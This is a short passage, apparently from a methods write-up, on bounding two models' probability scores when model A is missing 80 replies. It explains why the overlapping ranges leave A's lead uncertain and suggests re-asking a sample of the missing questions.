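| Possible range for all replies | 0.166–0.246 | 0.206–0.226 |

The lower end of each range assumes that every missing reply would have scored a perfect 0, and the upper end assumes the worst score, 1. The ranges overlap, so A's lead isn't certain. The study can still report that A's missing replies would need to average above 0.50 to reverse the ranking, even if all of B's scored 0. A model that states 50% every time scores only 0.25, so A would have to be confidently wrong on a large share of its 80 missing replies. Asking A a random sample of those 80 questions again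 would give some evidence of whether it was.
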